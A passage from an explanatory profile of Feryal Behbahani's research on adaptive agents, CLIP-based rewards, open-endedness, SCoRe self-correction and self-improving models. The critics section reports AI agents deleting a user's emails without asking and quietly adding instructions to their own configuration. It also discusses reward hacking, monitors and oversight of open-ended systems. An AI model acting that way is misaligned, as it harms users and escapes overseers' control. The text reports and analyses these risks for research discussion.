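S5 did much better than the GRU on the last task, which depends most directly on recall. On the other four, it performed about as well as the GRU, though slightly worse on one. Speed was the clearer benefit, as S5 ran roughly five to six times as fast.

To test in-context learning, the team scrambled the agent's observations and controls with a random linear transformation, so the agent had to work out from experience what each signal meant. On the pole-balancing task, they trained agents on 16 trials per episode and tested them on 32. Unlike the GRU, S5 continued to perform well after the sixteenth trial. S5 also beat an LSTM across six simulated control tasks and transferred to some of the five new tasks without further training. It failed on a pendulum task whose observations, controls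 and rewards were all unfamiliar.

### Turning an image into a reward

XLand could check automatically whether AdA had reached its goal. Most settings have no such check, and Behbahani had already said in her Oxford talk that writing a reward by hand can be hard. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) used an existing model to judge from an image whether an agent had succeeded. The paper's contribution statement credits Behbahani with research vision, team leadership and agent research. Volodymyr Mnih shares the first two credits and also worked on the reward function.

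The method uses CLIP, a type of model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between them shows how well the text fits the image. A raw similarity is hard to interpret by itself, so the team compared the agent's goal with other possible goals. For an image o and a goal l,

$$p = \frac{\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau\big)}, \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p>\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

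The functions f and g convert the image and the text into numbers. The sum covers the goal and the alternatives, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The agent receives a reward of 1 only if p is above the threshold β.

Suppose an agent has to open Gmail on a phone, and the alternatives are the calculator and the clock. The numbers in this example are invented, with τ set to 0.02 and β to 0.8.

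| Screen | Gmail | Calculator | Clock | p for Gmail | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0 |

Gmail is the best match for both screens, but on the second the calculator matches almost as well, so the agent gets no reward. A threshold of 0.5 would reward both. It would catch more real successes but also reward more failures.

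The researchers trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The agents never received the true reward during training, yet it rose along with the CLIP reward. A consistent gap remained between the two because CLIP made mistakes. The team saw no reward hacking, in which an agent keeps increasing its measured reward while its real performance falls. They looked for it only within their training budget, so longer training might have produced it.

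Larger models gave better rewards. As the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they became more accurate at recognising success in recorded attempts in the house, and agents trained with them did better by the true measure. The wording of the prompt also mattered. "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what an image shows.

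Other researchers were working on the same idea. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), from two months earlier, also reports training agents with CLIP rewards without training CLIP further. Baumli and colleagues took the alternatives from a fixed list of goals known to be achievable, which is a limitation because an agent in a less controlled setting wouldn't have such a list.

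### Adaptive agents since 2023

AdA learned from scratch, whereas newer agents often start from a foundation model. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on the company's Gemini model that plays many 3D games and follows conversational instructions. The agent learned mostly from recordings of human players. It can also teach itself new skills in an unfamiliar game, using Gemini models to propose tasks and score its attempts.

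Work on dedicated in-context learners has also continued. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one agent across hundreds of tasks, and it outperformed earlier systems of this kind on new tasks. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) applies the approach to language models, which can use the rewards for their earlier attempts to improve the next one. How much an agent should rely on its memory is still an open question. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning in context with updating the weights, and its results suggest that weight updates can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

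### Her co-authors

Behbahani's collaborators changed along with her subjects. Nando de Freitas co-wrote three of her papers from 2019 and 2020, including the ones on meta-learning and Acme. From 2022 she worked more with Satinder Singh, listed on some papers as Satinder Baveja. In the dblp list, which runs to early 2025, he is a co-author on six of her papers, including all three of the 2023 papers above.

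Yannick Schroecker also worked on all three. Kate Baumli, Lei Zhang, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel worked on both AdA and the image-based rewards. In 2024 Baumli and Zhang researched language models with her, and Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel were her co-authors on Genie, a model that generates playable worlds, and on the open-endedness paper.

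## What has she argued and built on self-improving and open-ended AI?

Since 2024 Behbahani has worked mostly on systems that keep improving beyond the data they started with. She is fourth of eight authors on a position paper about open-endedness, led by Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. The paper reports no new experiments. She and her co-authors argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended, which requires it to keep producing things that are new to people but that people can still learn from.

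### A definition of open-endedness

The definition involves a system that produces a series of outputs and an observer who tries to predict them. The outputs could be aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of a game-playing agent. After seeing the first t outputs, the observer predicts a later one, number T, and ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The system shows novelty if

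$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a less predictable output still to come. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall\, T>t'>t:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that seeing more outputs always improves the prediction of later ones. A system with both properties is open-ended for that observer.

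A hypothetical program prints a row of coin flips. Each output repeats the earlier flips and adds a new one, so the first three outputs might be H, HT and HTT. The observer knows the flips so far and has to guess the rest, and each unknown flip adds one bit to the error.

| Outputs seen | Error on output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
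| 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 |

The error grows along each row, which makes the program's output novel, and shrinks down each column, which makes the output learnable. The program is therefore open-ended forever, although nobody would call it intelligent.

Hughes and colleagues use a television to show what the definition excludes. If it shows random static, the observer soon learns what static looks like, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, the observer keeps being surprised, but the old channels don't help to predict the next one. The coin program meets the definition because each output contains all the previous ones. The observer chooses what to predict, so one interested in theorems could ignore coin flips. This makes the definition very general but leaves the observer with the hard problem of deciding what is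 interesting.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is one of the paper's examples of an open-ended system. Human experts learned from its moves, yet further training kept producing policies that beat those experts. AlphaGo only played Go, whereas foundation models are general. But foundation models learn from a fixed dataset, so an observer who can model that dataset eventually stops being surprised by their output. The authors acknowledge that this could change if models were retrained on new data, or if they used their context to combine ideas while something outside the model checked the results.

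### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Behbahani and her co-authors argue that individuals and societies gain knowledge through open-ended invention, so an AI that exceeds them across the board must be able to invent too. They expected that scaling up models on existing data would soon stop being enough, because high-quality text may run out and written records seldom show how people arrived at a discovery. A system would have to learn how to make discoveries from experience, by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results.

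They suggest four overlapping ways to build such a system from foundation models:

- In reinforcement learning, a foundation model could stand in for the human observer and steer an agent towards behaviour that people would find new and interesting.
- In self-improvement, models would produce their own feedback and training data. The image-based rewards that Behbahani worked on in 2023 are one of the paper's examples.
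- Task generation would keep supplying problems just beyond an agent's current ability, using the web or a learned simulator.
- In evolutionary search, a language model would propose changes to a text or program and help select the best versions.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone. A system that has finished learning and beats every human at every task people do today would be superhuman, but it might never produce anything new again. Ruling out such a system requires counting endless discovery as one of the tasks, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. The practical claim, that open-ended methods are the fastest path to ASI, is easier to defend, but it is a forecast.

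The choice of observer also weakens the claim that open-endedness is "essential". Hughes and colleagues point out that an average Go player eventually can't learn from a superhuman program's unusual style, so the program is no longer open-ended for that player. An ASI could likewise become impossible for any human to learn from and still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once the observer is fixed, and that experiments could then measure how well people predict a system. But no finite experiment can show that a less predictable output will always follow, so they also allow systems to be open-ended up to a time limit, such as about a month for AdA.

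The forecast about scaling is still open. At least one research scientist at Google DeepMind still considers scaling models and data a possible route from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) lists it alongside three other pathways: new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

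### The safety problems

Hughes and colleagues call solutions to the safety problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. They want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together because the solutions may depend on how the system works.

The system could invent something harmful, or act on a discovery before anyone has checked it. It might also pursue the wrong goal or exploit a loophole in its instructions. For these problems, Behbahani and her co-authors suggest methods from reinforcement learning, such as limits on exploration and penalties for large side effects.

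Another danger is that people can't understand what the system produces and so can't oversee it. Behbahani and her co-authors propose tools that explain a model's internal workings, or systems designed to teach their users. Even if people understood the system well, it would be difficult to steer, since it may have no fixed objective to change and is unpredictable by design. People could guide the search directly, and the system should alert them to unexpected and important results. But according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

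They also warn that society may have to change its rules quickly, and that parts that are safe on their own may interact badly. They hope for a system that becomes safer after each failure, which would work only if the failures were small enough to recover from.

The paper's most distinctive safety argument is that a system people can no longer learn from is both unsafe and no longer open-ended for them, so developers who want open-endedness have a reason to keep their systems understandable. This offers limited protection, because learnability only requires an observer's predictions to keep improving. An observer whose error falls from 100 to 99 meets that condition but may still understand far too little to oversee the system.

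### Critics and later views

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, accept the definition but think that it makes the safety problem more serious. Their paper, apparently first titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, appeared at ICML 2026. They argue that a safety check on an open-ended system can go out of date. Let R_t(A) be the harm an observer at time t expects from output A, and ε the highest acceptable level. A check fails over time if

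$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\ R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

An early output can look safe and a later one exceed the limit, but novelty doesn't imply that this will happen. Novelty makes later outputs harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. The coin program's outputs, for example, remain unpredictable but harmless.

Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They give no proof, and their main example is the fast growth of OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents. It reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that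 added new instructions to its own configuration file, which went unnoticed for two weeks. The researchers present such cases as early signs, since fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use. The cases are better evidence about long-running agents with memory than about open-endedness.

The remedies Sheth and colleagues propose include lightweight monitors that pass doubtful cases to more capable ones, limits on how much each output can differ from the last, and overseers that adapt along with the system. They differ mostly on timing from Hughes and colleagues, who in 2024 wanted safety work to accompany development. Sheth and colleagues want the risks dealt with before large-scale deployment.

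Hughes returned to the subject of safety in a 2025 talk. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he argued that societies already handle a similar problem when they raise children within a culture of education, institutions and norms. On this view, open-ended AI embedded in human culture might be safer than AI isolated in a laboratory. The comparison is limited, because children take many years to grow up and end up with roughly the same abilities as other people. The write-up includes no reply to Sheth and colleagues, and the views in it are Hughes's own.

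Tim Rocktäschel, the 2024 paper's last author, gave a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. According to the abstract, ICLR's *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, combining open-endedness with foundation models "points towards automating innovation itself". According to his London Tech Week speaker biography, *Tim Rocktaschel*, he has since left Google DeepMind, where he led the open-endedness team, and is a professor at University College London.

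### Teaching a model to correct itself

Behbahani's clearest contribution to self-improvement is SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a method for training language models to fix their own mistakes, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). She and Aleksandra Faust jointly supervised the project. According to the contribution statement, Behbahani also advised on the initial idea and gave input on the final method. Aviral Kumar and Rishabh Agarwal conceived the idea, and Kumar and Vincent Zhuang led the paper.

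The model answers a question, is told that there might be an error, and tries again without being told whether its first answer was right. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It correctly calculated the product as 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder when divided by 7, and got the correct answer, 3.

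A language model without special training can do worse on its second attempt at a problem than on its first. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. It corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

The team tried fine-tuning the model on examples of good corrections, using both successful corrections from the model itself and wrong answers artificially paired with right ones. The best version improved accuracy by only 1.8 points between attempts. One reason was that the examples contained a fixed set of old mistakes. The model got better at correcting those, but worse at correcting the new mistakes it made as training changed it. Behavioural cloning has a similar weakness. The other reason was that the models often learned to leave their first answer almost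 unchanged.

Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the problem of old mistakes because the model practises on its own current answers. But the model can still earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to correct mistakes. SCoRe discourages this in two stages.

Stage I rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to the original model's behaviour:

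$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(y_2,y^*) - \beta_2\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x_1)\big)\big]$$

Here y₂ is the second answer, y* is the correct one, and the reward r̂ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL term penalises changes to the first answer, and β₂ sets the size of the penalty. The model can't do better by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to make useful changes in the second.

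Stage II trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$\hat b = \alpha\,\big(\hat r(y_2,y^*) - \hat r(y_1,y^*)\big)$$

The team set α to 10. Ignoring a small penalty for drifting from the original model, this gives the following rewards.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 + 0 = 1 |
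| Wrong | Wrong | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 − 10 = −10 |

A bonus this large could encourage deliberate mistakes, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 in total, while two right answers earn only 2. The team trained each attempt on its own immediate reward, so the bonus for a correction doesn't reward a mistake on the first attempt.

### How well SCoRe worked

The team tested SCoRe on 500 MATH problems and, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. In the table, "paired examples" means fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones.

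| Test | Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| MATH | Paired examples | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| HumanEval | Original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| HumanEval | Paired examples | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Most of the gain came because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% of problems to 1.4%. The share of problems where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, that share nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

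A model trained with reinforcement learning to answer only once scored 61.8% on MATH, 2.6 points lower than a model trained with the full SCoRe procedure. Removing Stage I reduced the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus instead reduced it to 2.6.

The team trained SCoRe's model for only one round of correction, and further rounds added little. Training also needed an answer key or tests for the code, which many real questions lack. Newer reasoning models have far surpassed these 2024 results. Developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, and the models often check and revise their work within a single response, as SCoRe's model occasionally did.

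### Genie and many-shot learning

Genie turns a picture into a simple playable game. Behbahani is thirteenth of 25 authors on *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), so her share of the work is unclear. Like ViBe, Genie learned from video with no record of anyone's actions. One part of the model compressed the change between successive frames into one of eight codes, and another part learned to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. The codes came to work like buttons on a controller. The model had 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of 2D platform games, but it ran at only about one frame per second with a memory of 16 frames. By 2025, Genie 3 could generate worlds from text at 24 frames per second and keep them coherent for minutes, according to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025). Such worlds could supply the endless tasks that the open-endedness paper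 calls for.

Behbahani also worked with Agarwal and Faust on *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), as the thirteenth of 15 authors. Early language models had room for only a few worked examples in their input. Longer inputs let researchers provide hundreds or even thousands, which substantially improved performance on various tasks, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). That paper questions the common practice of choosing the examples at random.

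### The 2025 workshop

In April 2025 Behbahani, Kumar, Agarwal and three other researchers organised an ICLR workshop on models that improve by training on data they or other models generate (Setlur, Kang and colleagues, in *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*). The organisers write on their website, *Scaling Self-Improving Foundation Models* (2025), that developers will soon run short of good human data. They define self-improvement more strictly than SCoRe does, because the model has no reliable answer key and must rely on learned judges that "can fail arbitrarily". They warn that a badly designed method can make a model collapse as training continues.

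Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this problem to be fundamental. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he argues that a language model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and build further mistakes on them. His objection is weaker where something independent can check the answers, as in SCoRe's training.

The organisers' statement calls safety "a core capability" that the field must study. It invites work on how behaviour changes during self-improvement and how to keep a model's values from drifting away from human values. It says the workshop's discussions shouldn't pose immediate risks, and that a better understanding of these methods should help with long-term catastrophic risks. The statement asks what tests developers should use but doesn't propose any.

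AI companies have since started using AI heavily in their own research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models had progressed about as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. In this case it is a company whose engineers use AI, rather than a single model learning from its own answers.

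Behbahani's known views on AI safety come from joint texts, mainly the position paper with seven co-authors and the workshop statement with five co-organisers. There is no known statement on safety by her alone, and no known interview or individual talk from 2025 or 2026. Her dblp list could also be missing more recent papers.
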